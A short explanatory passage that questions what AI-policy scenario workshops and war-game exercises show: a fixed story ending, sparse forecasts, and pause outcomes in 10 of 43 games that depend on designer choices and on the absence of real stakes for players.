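The workshop's organizers also chose the ending before the participants wrote the story, so the story describes a plausible path to a pause but isn't evidence that one is coming. The organizers asked for probabilities separately, but only five or six people on average answered each question, and Metaculus warned readers not to treat the numbers as fully authoritative.

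How often players slow down in scenario exercises doesn't show how likely a real slowdown is. If ten of 43 games ended in an agreement to pause, that 23% would depend on the designers' choices about how dangerous the models are, how quickly rivals catch up and which crises occur. Players also know they are in an exercise. A participant who plays the president can give up a lead over China without losing an election, and one who runs a company can stop training without having to pay real bills for computing power.
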